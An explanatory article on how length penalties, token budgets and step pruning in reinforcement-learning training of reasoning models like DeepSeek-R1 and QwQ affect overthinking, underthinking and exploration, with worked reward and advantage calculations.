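# Length penalties, compressed reasoning and the loss of exploration in reasoning models

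## What are overthinking and exploration in a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is often thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). In it, the model sets up the problem, calculates, checks, and sometimes switches to a different approach. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models well known in 2024. Open models with visible traces followed, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview from Alibaba's Qwen team.

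Much of what reasoning models write looks redundant. They restate results, check sums that don't need checking, and solve a problem a second time by the same method. Because every token takes time and money to generate, developers began in 2025 to train models to write less by setting token budgets, reducing the reward for long outputs, removing individual steps, or training on shortened traces. This can save a lot of time and money, but it may also remove some of the search that models need to solve hard problems.

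### Learning from checkable answers

When a program can check the answer to a problem, developers can train a model on outcomes alone. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, called rollouts, and the program scores each one 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes rollouts that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources than methods that need a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going.

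*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 rollouts per question. If 4 are correct, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43. A correct rollout therefore scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a rollout receives the same score, whether it was part of the decisive step or a detour. If all 16 rollouts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

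### Why this training tends to lengthen traces

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without first showing it worked examples. They rewarded correct answers and a fixed layout. They set a maximum response length but did not otherwise reward or penalize length. During training, the average response still grew steadily, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When they raised the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, length and accuracy both jumped.

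The obvious explanation for long traces is that writing more helps and isn't penalized. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) make the statistical argument that a longer trace has more chances to contain the correct step, so longer traces earn reward more often. Training reinforces the whole of a successful trace, so it reinforces the padding as much as the correct step.

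Responses may also grow longer because of a bias in the training algorithm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, so the bias should mainly lengthen wrong answers. To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with and without the division. In both runs, length rose along with reward at first. With the division, length kept rising after the reward had begun to level off. Without it, wrong answers were substantially shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) identifies the same bias and also finds that training on both correct and incorrect responses gave longer outputs than training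 on correct ones only.

So a growing trace is weak evidence of growing skill, though the bias may not be large everywhere. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to grade-school problems lengthened from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO while correct ones stayed at 212, but the comparison covers only 100 problems. Responses can also get shorter as accuracy improves, as they did in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) when reinforcement learning was applied to small vision-language models that already had instruction training. Rewarding length directly then produced longer responses but no better reasoning.

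### The first measurements

Overthinking means spending tokens that do not raise the chance of a correct answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) also counts tokens that bring "marginal" gains, which is probably closer to how most people in the field use the word. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024) reported the first systematic measurements, for QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems: elementary-school word problems (ASDIV), grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and high-school competition problems (MATH500).

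When asked to add 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview gave the answer within 39 tokens but continued to 901, solving the problem thirteen times in all. Chen and colleagues sorted the thirteen solutions into seven strategies, one of which converts the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. On the test sets, the models usually produced two to four solutions per problem. In more than 92% of the responses that reached the correct answer, the first solution already had it, and that solution generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. The models also wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. On MATH500, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions at the two lowest difficulty levels and 3.0 at the two highest.

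Chen and colleagues define a "solution" as a stretch of the trace that contains an explicit answer, so any trial and error before the first answer is part of the first solution. Their finding is about what models do after they have an answer, and the 92% doesn't show whether the earlier trial and error was necessary.

Longer reasoning does not always prevent errors, either. Dai and colleagues give a word problem in which Sam and Harry split 100 feet of fence, Harry gets 60 feet more than Sam, and the question is how much is left over for Sam. Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that Sam gets 20 feet, but then questioned the phrase "left over", considered a translation error, and answered 0 after 6,091 tokens.

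Underthinking is the opposite problem, in which a model stops or abandons an approach before working it through. An overlapping team described it a month later in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They used harder problems (the top level of MATH500, graduate-level science questions and AIME) and split each trace into "thoughts" at the points where the approach really changed. On AIME 2024, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. In one trace of 25 thoughts, QwQ-32B-Preview began with an idea that would have solved the problem, but dropped it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more and guessed.

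An underthinking model can still write a very long trace because it keeps starting again.

Comparing right and wrong answers cannot show that switching between thoughts causes errors, since hard problems lead to more of both. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the abandoned thoughts were any good. They gave two other models the problem, one thought and the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. By this test, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because in a check on 90 examples the models wrongly accepted about 18% of the bad thoughts. If such errors were independent, a response made of ten bad thoughts would still seem to contain a good one about 87% of the time.

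Their intervention is better evidence. As the model wrote, they lowered the probability of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Premature switching seems to lower accuracy, at least in the weaker model.

A model can have both faults, and fixing one may worsen the other. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) scores them together for this reason. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model that writes no separate trace, gets 92.8 on the simple questions and 8.8 on the hard ones. Its combined score is only 16.1 because the benchmark uses an average that gives much more weight to the lower score.

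### Three meanings of exploration

Researchers use the word "exploration" for several different things, and a training method could damage one and spare another. An algebra problem that Guo and colleagues print helps to keep them apart. For a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x.

Search within a trace means trying something, checking it and backtracking, all inside one chain of thought. For example, an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero squared an equation twice and arrived at x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, which has no obvious method of solution. It then wrote "Wait, wait", returned to the original equation and began to go through the steps again. Words like "wait" are weak evidence of search on their own. Liu and colleagues found "wait" and "aha" in the base model's outputs before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflects more often, but they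 did not find that its reflection necessarily went with higher accuracy.

Suppose the same model attempts the problem again from scratch. It may square twice and get the same quartic. Or it may call the inner root y, so that y = √(a + x), x² = a − y and y² = a + x. Subtracting one equation from the other gives y² − x² = x + y, so y − x = 1, which leads to the quadratic x² + x + 1 = a. Its only non-negative root, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, is the answer. Diversity across samples is how much separate attempts differ in approach, not merely in wording. Researchers often estimate it indirectly with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Liu and colleagues used pass@8 to measure how well a base model explores.

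The third meaning concerns training. Suppose 16 rollouts of this problem all square twice and fail. Every reward is 0, and the model learns nothing. If one of the 16 finds the substitution, GRPO gives it a score of about +3.9, and that route becomes more likely next time. Training can only reinforce what the model samples, so the variety of rollouts limits what it can find. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Training can also reduce this variety as successful routes displace the others. In the extreme case, called entropy collapse, the rollouts become nearly alike.

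These three can change independently. A model might write the same thirteen solutions in every trace, searching widely within each one but adding no variety across samples. When Wang and colleagues discouraged switching in QwQ-32B-Preview, the model switched less within each trace, yet the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at an AIME problem succeeded rose from 62.7% to 74.0%. Better attempts could explain that rise as easily as more varied ones. A length penalty directly discourages search within a trace. Whether it also reduces variety among samples, or among the rollouts that later training depends on, has to be tested separately.

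### Redundant in hindsight

To reduce overthinking, Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview to prefer shortened versions of its own correct responses. When those versions kept only the text up to the first correct answer, the trained model's average MATH500 response fell from 2,408 tokens to 1,016, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%, a difference of ten problems out of 500. When they also kept the next solution that reached the correct answer, accuracy was 92.8% with an average of 1,331 tokens. Differences of this size could be partly noise, but Chen and colleagues read them as a sign that harder problems need some reflection, and that interpretation deserves to be taken seriously.

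Cutting a trace at its first correct answer requires knowing the correct answer, which isn't available to the model while it is writing. At that point, a correct first solution may look just like a wrong one, and a habit of checking that wastes tokens in nine cases out of ten may correct an error in the tenth. Similarly, a failed approach doesn't appear in the finished proof, but ruling it out may have led to the approach that worked. Text that looks redundant once the answer is known may have been needed to find it, so every method of shortening raises the question of how much of the text it removes was needed.

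## What do length budgets and length penalties reward and punish?

When training rewards only correctness, a right answer of 20,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 1,000. Developers who want shorter traces usually start by making the reward depend on length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, fitted most of these schemes to one pattern, with a term for correctness, a term for length, and a rule for which responses the length term applies to. The effect on exploration depends a lot on whether wrong answers also lose reward for being long. It also depends on what counts as long, which could mean longer than the model's other attempts at the problem, a number in the prompt, or a fixed limit.

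### Long compared with the model's other attempts

Kimi k1.5 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2025. Its responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning, which improved its results but made training and use expensive. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, dealt with this by adding a length reward. The model writes k responses to each problem. If len(i) is the length of response i, and min_len and max_len are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses, then

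λ = 0.5 − (len(i) − min_len) / (max_len − min_len)

λ falls linearly from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives λ as its length reward. A wrong one receives min(0, λ), so it gains nothing by being short but loses reward if its length is in the longer half of the range. If all k responses have the same length, the length reward is zero. The team multiplied the length reward by a weight and added it to the usual 1 or 0 for correctness. With any weight below 2, the longest correct response still earns more than any wrong one.

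The rule for wrong answers teaches the model to fail faster on problems that it can't solve at all. Suppose all eight responses to a problem fail, four at 6,000 tokens and four at 14,000, and the weight is 1. The short failures earn 0 and the long ones −0.5, for an average of −0.25. Compared with that average, the short failures score +0.25 and the long ones −0.25, so training makes short failures more likely. With a reward for correctness alone, the model would have learned nothing from this group. If the problem needs a longer search than the model has managed so far, the rule favors shorter responses when longer ones are needed.

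However, in many long failures the model is repeating itself rather than searching, and discouraging that kind of length loses nothing. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that small models write more when they are wrong, often because they are stuck in a loop. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong answers. One response contained the word "wait" 577 times and the same paragraph 180 times.

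*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares the two rules on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Giving a length reward only to correct answers led to higher accuracy and shorter responses than giving it to all answers. According to the paper, when short wrong answers also earn a length reward, they receive about as much reward as long correct ones, which weakens the pressure to shorten the correct ones. This argument applies only partly to the Kimi formula, because min(0, λ) already denies short wrong answers a bonus.

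The Kimi Team also delayed the penalty. In preliminary experiments it could slow down early training, so they trained without it at first and then applied it at a constant strength. Another part of their report suggests a further reason to wait. Conventional reinforcement learning would estimate the value of each reasoning step and mark down a step that contains an error. The Kimi Team chose not to do this, because a trace that makes an error, recovers and reaches the right answer can teach the model trial and error. Recovering takes tokens, so a length penalty works against this, and delaying the penalty at least gives the model a chance to learn to recover first.

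Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, left wrong answers out of the penalty altogether. Their reward is

reward = correct × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z = (length − mean) / standard deviation

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the correct rollouts for the same problem, so z is 0 for a correct rollout of average length and +1 for one that is a standard deviation longer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α, also between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The reward for a right answer is between 1 − α and 1, so it is always higher than the reward for a wrong answer, which is 0 at any length.

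Arora and Zanette used this reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the 7-billion-parameter version, two small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They trained for 100 steps on about 3,200 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and values of α from 0.05 to 0.4.

One length penalty standardises lengths within each problem so that correct answers to hard problems, which are longer, don't lose more reward than correct answers to easy ones. If every correct answer to a problem takes about 14,000 tokens, an answer of that length loses no more reward than a 500-token answer to a problem where 500 is normal.

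But this also means that the penalty keeps favoring shorter responses, however short they already are. If the correct rollouts differ by only 50 tokens, the longest loses as much reward as it would if they differed by 5,000. The same is true of the Kimi formula until the lengths are exactly equal. The shortening stops when responses become too short to reach the right answer and so earn nothing.

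### Long compared with a request

In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to match a length given in the prompt. To each training problem they added an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, which they drew at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward is

reward = correct − α·|n_target − n_actual|

where n_target is the requested length, n_actual is the length of the response, and α is 0.0003. A right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, and one that misses by 2,000 earns 0.4. Wrong answers lose reward for missing the target as well.

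This reward penalises a response for falling short of the target length as much as for exceeding it. If the prompt sets a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns −0.05, while a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens earns 0. In general, a correct answer that misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer that meets it. Such large misses were probably rare in training, because responses could not exceed about 4,000 tokens and only very short or very long targets left room for them. Milder pressure to use the requested length was common, and Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward pushes the model to do this even when fewer tokens would be enough.

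They then trained a second version, L1-Max, in which the request is an upper limit:

reward = correct × clip(α·(n_target − n_actual) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function raises any value below 0 to 0 and lowers any value above 1 to 1. A right answer exactly at the limit gets 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, a right answer 1,667 tokens under the limit gets the full 1, and one 1,667 tokens over it gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. The reward changes gradually between those points, so going slightly over the limit lowers it only slightly. Saving more than 1,667 tokens adds no reward, so this penalty, unlike those that compare rollouts with each other, stops favoring shorter answers beyond that point.

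Because the targets are random, the same problem can come with a small target in one group of rollouts and a large one in another. This should teach the model to write briefly only when asked, so a user with a hard problem can ask for more. Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. After their training, its average length on mathematics problems was within about 3% of the request. Their budgets were small for a reasoning model, but NAVER, a South Korean company, later used both rewards on its own reasoning model with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), NAVER trained the model for about 300 steps with exact targets and then about 100 with upper limits.

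### Long compared with a fixed limit

The truncation penalty has the simplest formula:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct and the response has at most L tokens; otherwise 0

Developers set a maximum response length, L, for training. The training program cuts off any response that reaches L and, finding no final answer, scores it as wrong.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried this with limits of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which can normally write up to 32,768. Under truncation, more than 45% of the training responses hit the limit at first, and more than 10% still did after 200 steps. A single limit for all problems mostly affects the hard ones, since over 75% of the model's responses to AIME problems were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500.

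Truncation doesn't penalize the loops that Zhang and colleagues found any more than training on correctness alone does, because a response stuck in a loop never gives the right answer and so earns 0 with or without the limit. A truncation penalty changes the reward only for responses that would have reached the right answer after the limit. Some of those responses found the answer early and then used thousands of tokens to check it, while others needed the whole length to find it, but all of them earn 0.

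A harsher length penalty does discourage loops. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a wrong answer 0 for accuracy and an overlong response −1. The model therefore scores higher by guessing before the limit than by running past it, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong.

### A worked example

What the model learns depends on each rollout's advantage, which here means its reward minus the group's average. The example below uses Arora and Zanette's reward with α = 0.4 and eight rollouts per problem. (They actually compared each rollout with the average of the other seven, which makes every advantage 8/7 as large and changes no signs.)

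Take a hard problem that the model solves in two attempts out of eight, once in 6,000 tokens and once in 14,000. The mean length of the correct rollouts is 10,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 4,000, so z is −1 for the short one and +1 for the long one. Since σ(−1) is 0.269 and σ(1) is 0.731, the rewards are

1 − 0.4 × 0.269 = 0.892 and 1 − 0.4 × 0.731 = 0.708

The other six rollouts earn 0, so the group's average reward is 1.6/8 = 0.2. Subtracting that average gives the short correct answer an advantage of +0.692 and the long correct answer +0.508, so training reinforces both, but the long one less.

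Suppose instead that the model solves an easy problem on all eight attempts, using 2,000 tokens on four and 6,000 on the other four. As before, z is −1 for the short answers and +1 for the long ones, and the rewards are 0.892 and 0.708. With no failures this time to lower it, the average reward is 0.8. The short answers have an advantage of +0.092 and the long ones −0.092, so training makes the long ones less likely even though they are correct.

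Truncating at 8,000 tokens almost reverses these results. All eight answers to the easy problem fit within the limit and get a reward of 1, so every advantage is 0 and training doesn't favor shorter answers. On the hard problem, the 6,000-token answer gets 1 and the rest get 0, including the correct answer at 14,000 tokens. The average reward is 0.125, so the long correct answer has an advantage of −0.125, the same as an incorrect answer.

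| Rollout | Correctness only | Length penalty, α = 0.4 | Length penalty, divided by standard deviation | Truncation at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, correct, 6,000 tokens | +0.75 | +0.692 | +1.98 | +0.875 |
| Hard problem, correct, 14,000 tokens | +0.75 | +0.508 | +1.45 | −0.125 |
| Hard problem, wrong (six rollouts) | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.57 | −0.125 |
| Easy problem, correct, 2,000 tokens (four rollouts) | 0 | +0.092 | +1 | 0 |
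| Easy problem, correct, 6,000 tokens (four rollouts) | 0 | −0.092 | −1 | 0 |

Truncation can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. Suppose the 14,000-token answer had been the only correct one. With a reward for correctness alone, its advantage would have been +0.875. With truncation, all eight rollouts earn 0, so its advantage is 0 too. Groups with no reward are common early in such training. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports them for nearly half of its problems.

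Liu, Zhou and colleagues proposed a small change that avoids both problems. They raised the hard limit well above the target length and gave correct answers within the target a bonus of 0.5. With a target of 8,000 tokens, the shorter of the two correct answers to the hard problem would earn 1.5 and the longer one 1. If wrong answers earn 0, the longer one would have an advantage of about +0.69.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

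The advantages above leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which greatly changes the balance between easy and hard problems.

On the easy problem, the rewards are 0.892 and 0.708, with a standard deviation of 0.092. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages into +1 and −1. On the hard problem, the standard deviation is 0.35 and the long correct answer's advantage becomes +1.45. Before the division, the push against the long answer to the easy problem was less than a fifth as strong as the push for the long answer to the hard one. Afterwards it is about two thirds as strong.

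Lowering α doesn't help with the easy problem. With α = 0.05 the rewards there would be 0.987 and 0.963, but the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Arora and Zanette give a more general version of the argument. If all the rollouts are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The best rollout then has an advantage of

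(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

and α has dropped out. When they ran their method with the division, responses shortened very fast and accuracy fell sharply. They left the division out of their main experiments for this reason.

Even without a length penalty, the division gives the most weight to the easiest and hardest problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight on a small improvement as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the problem's solve rate. The weight is 2 when the model solves half its attempts and about 4.1 when it solves one in 16 or 15 in 16. A problem that the model always solves would normally drop out of training, but a length penalty brings it back by making the rewards unequal. The division then scales up those small differences until they matter as much as the difference between right and wrong.

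Developers can avoid this without giving up the division. *APR* (2026) recommends DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards any group in which all the rollouts are right or all are wrong. The length penalty then only adjusts the differences between correct answers in groups that also contain wrong ones. In the worked example, this would remove the easy problem, which is the source of all the downward pressure on long correct answers. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) addresses the same distortion in a penalty whose strength depends on difficulty. It finds that applying that weighting to the advantages instead of the rewards keeps accuracy higher as responses get shorter.

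### Where the pressure falls

In the worked example, the length penalty pushed down long correct answers only on the easy problem. More generally, it does this only when most attempts succeed. If the correct rollouts split evenly between two lengths, the group's average reward with α = 0.4 is 0.8 times the share of rollouts that are correct. The long correct rollouts get a reward of 0.708, so their advantage is negative only when that share is above about 88%. With eight rollouts, the threshold is roughly seven correct. Even an extremely long correct answer, with a reward close to the minimum of 0.6, has a positive advantage until about three quarters of the attempts succeed. With α = 0.1, the threshold for the even split rises to about 98%.

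The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so when every rollout is correct but a length penalty makes their rewards differ, some correct rollouts must get negative advantages. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) makes this point and proposes using a short trial at the start of training to choose a penalty strength at which a response with the group's highest reward and average length would rarely get a negative advantage.

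A fixed price per token behaves differently. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analysed a reward in which a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − γL, with the same γ for every problem, and a wrong answer earns 0. If ρ is the share of rollouts that are correct and L̄ is their average length, the group's average reward is ρ(1 − γL̄), and a correct answer of L tokens has an advantage of

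(1 − ρ) − γ(L − ρL̄)

Peng and colleagues object that this formula compares L with ρL̄ instead of L̄. Because ρ is small on a hard problem, the formula compares each correct answer with only a fraction of the usual length of a correct answer. They conclude that training penalises correct answers to hard problems too heavily.

That seems too strong. When ρ is small, the term 1 − ρ is large. For a correct answer of average length, the whole expression simplifies to (1 − ρ)(1 − γL̄), which is positive as long as γL̄ is below 1. So the low baseline makes the reinforcement weaker but doesn't turn it into a push in the other direction. An answer's advantage becomes negative only when its length exceeds

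ρL̄ + (1 − ρ)/γ

With γ = 0.00002, the hard problem's two correct answers would earn 0.88 and 0.72, close to the rewards in the worked example. The advantage then becomes negative at 40,000 tokens for the hard problem and 4,000 for the easy one.

Peng and colleagues are more persuasive about the size of γ. A fixed penalty per token subtracts more from long answers, which hard problems need. With γ = 0.0001, the 14,000-token answer would earn −0.4, less than a wrong answer, and training would make it less likely even though only two of the eight attempts succeeded. Arora and Zanette's reward prevents this by standardising lengths within each problem and keeping the reward for every correct answer above that for every wrong one.

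Even a well-designed length penalty affects learning on hard problems. In the worked example, the two correct answers to the hard problem had an average advantage of +0.6, compared with +0.75 for correctness alone, so the model learns from its correct answers about a fifth more slowly. The longer correct answer also gains less than the shorter one. If training includes many problems like this one, the shorter approach will gradually displace the longer one, even though neither ever has a negative advantage. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation removes most of the slowdown, but the shorter answer still gains more than the longer one.

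The penalty can also shorten reasoning on hard problems by changing the model's habits. The same network solves easy and hard problems, so if training makes it less likely to write "wait" and check its work on easy ones, it may check less on hard ones too. Peng and colleagues found that brevity learned on competition problems spreads to easy ones. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO and a fixed penalty per token, using only problems from AIME and another American competition, AMC. Its average response to AIME 2025 problems fell from 12,158 tokens to 10,160. On GSM8K, whose grade-school problems were not in the training set, it fell from 1,683 to 421, and accuracy fell as well. These results don't show whether brevity learned on easy problems spreads as readily to hard ones, which matters more for exploration.

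None of these rewards depends on the content of the tokens. If the 14,000-token answer consists of 5,000 tokens of necessary search and 9,000 of repeated checking, Arora and Zanette's reward lowers the advantage of both equally. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) calls this problem "credit confounding". A training method would have to score parts of the trace separately to shorten the checking without shortening the search.

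## Can a redundant step be told from a needed one?

Step pruning removes or penalises individual steps of a trace rather than shortening the whole response, so it needs a test of which steps are redundant. Researchers have proposed several tests, which differ most in how they treat failed attempts, a large part of a model's search.

### Removing steps from a finished trace

The simplest way to find out whether a model needed a step is to delete it and see whether the model still gets the answer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, chose the steps to delete by a measure called step entropy. Before each token, a language model gives every possible next token w a probability p(w). The entropy of that distribution is

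H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

H is close to 0 when the model is almost certain what comes next, 1 when two tokens are equally likely, and 2 when four are. The entropy of a step is the sum of H over its tokens. A long step gets a high sum just by being long, so Li and colleagues also define a version that averages H over the tokens.

The information a step adds about the final answer, given all the other steps, provably can't exceed the step's entropy. So a step that the model was nearly certain to write adds little, though a high-entropy step may add nothing either. A step can also be useful without adding information in this sense. The expression 17 × 24 already determines the result, 408, so writing 408 down adds no information, but a model that can't do the multiplication in one go may need to write it down before it can continue.

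To test the measure, they took finished traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, replaced some steps with a placeholder, and had the model write only the final answer. When they masked the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy on 50 problems held steady until 80% of the steps were masked. When they masked the highest-entropy steps first, accuracy fell immediately, and with more than 40% of the steps masked, the model did worse than with no reasoning. Masking steps at random began to lower accuracy at about 40%.

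The masked 80% of steps contain only about 40% of the tokens, so the average masked step is about a sixth as long as the average step that stays. Results on competition problems are mixed. Masking 80% of steps lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 56.7%. The 14-billion-parameter version lost about 7 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, while Qwen3-8B gained 2 points on one and lost 1 on the other. A drop of 7 points is only two problems, so chance could explain it. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 7-billion-parameter model's losses of 1.6 and 1.1 points on two training sets, which have about 130,000 problems between them. Low-entropy steps seem to be mostly dispensable, at least when the model is given the rest of the finished trace.

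That condition matters a lot because the model wrote the remaining steps with the masked ones in view. If a masked step worked out that 17 × 24 = 408 and a later step used the result, the later step still contains 408. The experiment measures how much of the reasoning a model can do without when it reads off an answer, which may be much more than it can do without when it is looking for one.

Pruning low-entropy steps should tend to keep the points where a model chooses between approaches, since those should be among the uncertain ones, and remove the routine working in between. That would help preserve exploration, but it could also preserve pointless digressions, which can have high entropy too.

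Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, look at what a step contains. Their method, PACE, combines four signals:

- how similar the step is to the one before it
- how similar it is to the question
- how much information it carries for its length, according to a small language model
- how much it changes a numerical summary of the text so far

PACE deletes steps that are repetitive or off topic. If a relevant step is wordy or makes little progress, a language model merges it into its neighbour.

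Lee and Yu applied PACE to solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, removed the final answers, and had the model work them out again from the compressed text. On grade-school mathematics, common-sense questions and school science, PACE cut tokens by 31% to 53%, and accuracy stayed within a point of the original. Deleting half the steps at random lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by 15 points, so the model can't recover from just any deletion. Deleting the steps that seemed to make no progress, instead of merging them, lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, so even those steps had some use.

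They also show that checking whether a step is correct doesn't establish whether it is needed. They inserted true but redundant steps into human-written solutions and gave the altered solutions to models trained to judge reasoning steps. One of these models, with 72 billion parameters, accepted 84% of the exact duplicates. The measure behind PACE caught every duplicate, but it also marked about half of the original steps for changes, almost all for merging and very few for deletion.

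These solutions averaged only about 215 tokens on the mathematics problems, so they contained little search that compression could remove. Comparing steps with the question could be risky on long traces. In the nested-root problem that Guo and colleagues present, the substitution that works introduces a new quantity that the solver isn't asked to find, and such a step might well get a low similarity score. Lee and Yu acknowledge that they checked only final answers, so they don't know whether the model would have continued its reasoning in the same way from a compressed trace.

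### Training on shortened traces

Editing a finished trace doesn't reduce the compute used to write it. To reduce that compute, developers have to train the model to write the short version itself.

*TokenSkip* (Xia and colleagues, 2025) removes tokens that it rates as unimportant and trains the model on the rest. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 5.2% on MATH500 while saving 11% of tokens, and by 12.3% on AIME 2024 while saving 27.5%. Single tokens may be too small a unit to cut, because a token that is easy to predict, such as a minus sign, can still be necessary for an equation to be correct. When Li and colleagues removed the lowest-entropy tokens, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell sharply once 20% of the tokens were gone. Removing whole low-entropy steps caused no such drop up to 40%.

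Li and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on traces with 80% of the steps masked, and followed this with reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and skipped steps. The model used 35% fewer tokens on MATH500, but its accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.0%. Masking the same share of steps in its finished traces had not reduced its accuracy on that test. The model may therefore need some steps while writing that can be removed afterwards. But the choice of training data could also explain the drop in accuracy. They excluded every example longer than 4,096 tokens, which left 70,000 of the 130,000 and probably removed many of the hardest problems.

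*ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's attempts at the same problem. It samples 16 traces for each of about 10,000 competition problems and looks for steps in different traces that mean the same thing. Where two traces share such a step, it can join the beginning of one to the continuation of the other, provided the join doesn't raise the model's uncertainty about the text. By this test, a stretch of reasoning is redundant if there is a shorter way from the same point to the correct answer.

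Pan and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of responses to prefer a correct response with few steps and few tokens over a longer one. The longer response could be wrong, or correct but with at least five more steps and 1.5 times as many tokens. Because the preferred response was always the shorter one, the pairs included no case in which a longer search found the answer and a shorter attempt missed it.

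Even so, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 58.3% on AIME 2024 and from 92.4% to 93.0% on MATH500, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version also improved slightly on both years of AIME. Correct answers used 28% fewer tokens on average. One reason may be that the shortest correct path gets longer as problems get harder, so the training examples don't push the model to be equally brief on every problem.

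### Scoring steps during reinforcement learning

Other methods leave the text alone and change how strongly training reinforces each step. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call theirs SWAP. It divides a trace into steps of about 350 tokens, and after each step it measures how likely the model would be to give the correct answer if it had to answer at that point. If ℓ(k) is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after step k, the step's gain is

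g(k) = ℓ(k) − ℓ(k − 1)

SWAP penalises a correct response only if it is longer than the median correct response to the same problem. The total penalty is the excess length divided by the median. SWAP splits this penalty among the steps in proportion to exp(−g(k)/τ), where g(k) is the gain from step k and τ sets how strongly the gains affect the split. For example, if the median is 4,000 tokens and a response has 6,000, the total penalty is 0.5. If that response had two steps, with gains of 1 and 0, and τ were 1, the step with no gain would take 73% of the penalty. SWAP also gives a step a bonus if it raises the probability of the correct answer above its previous peak.

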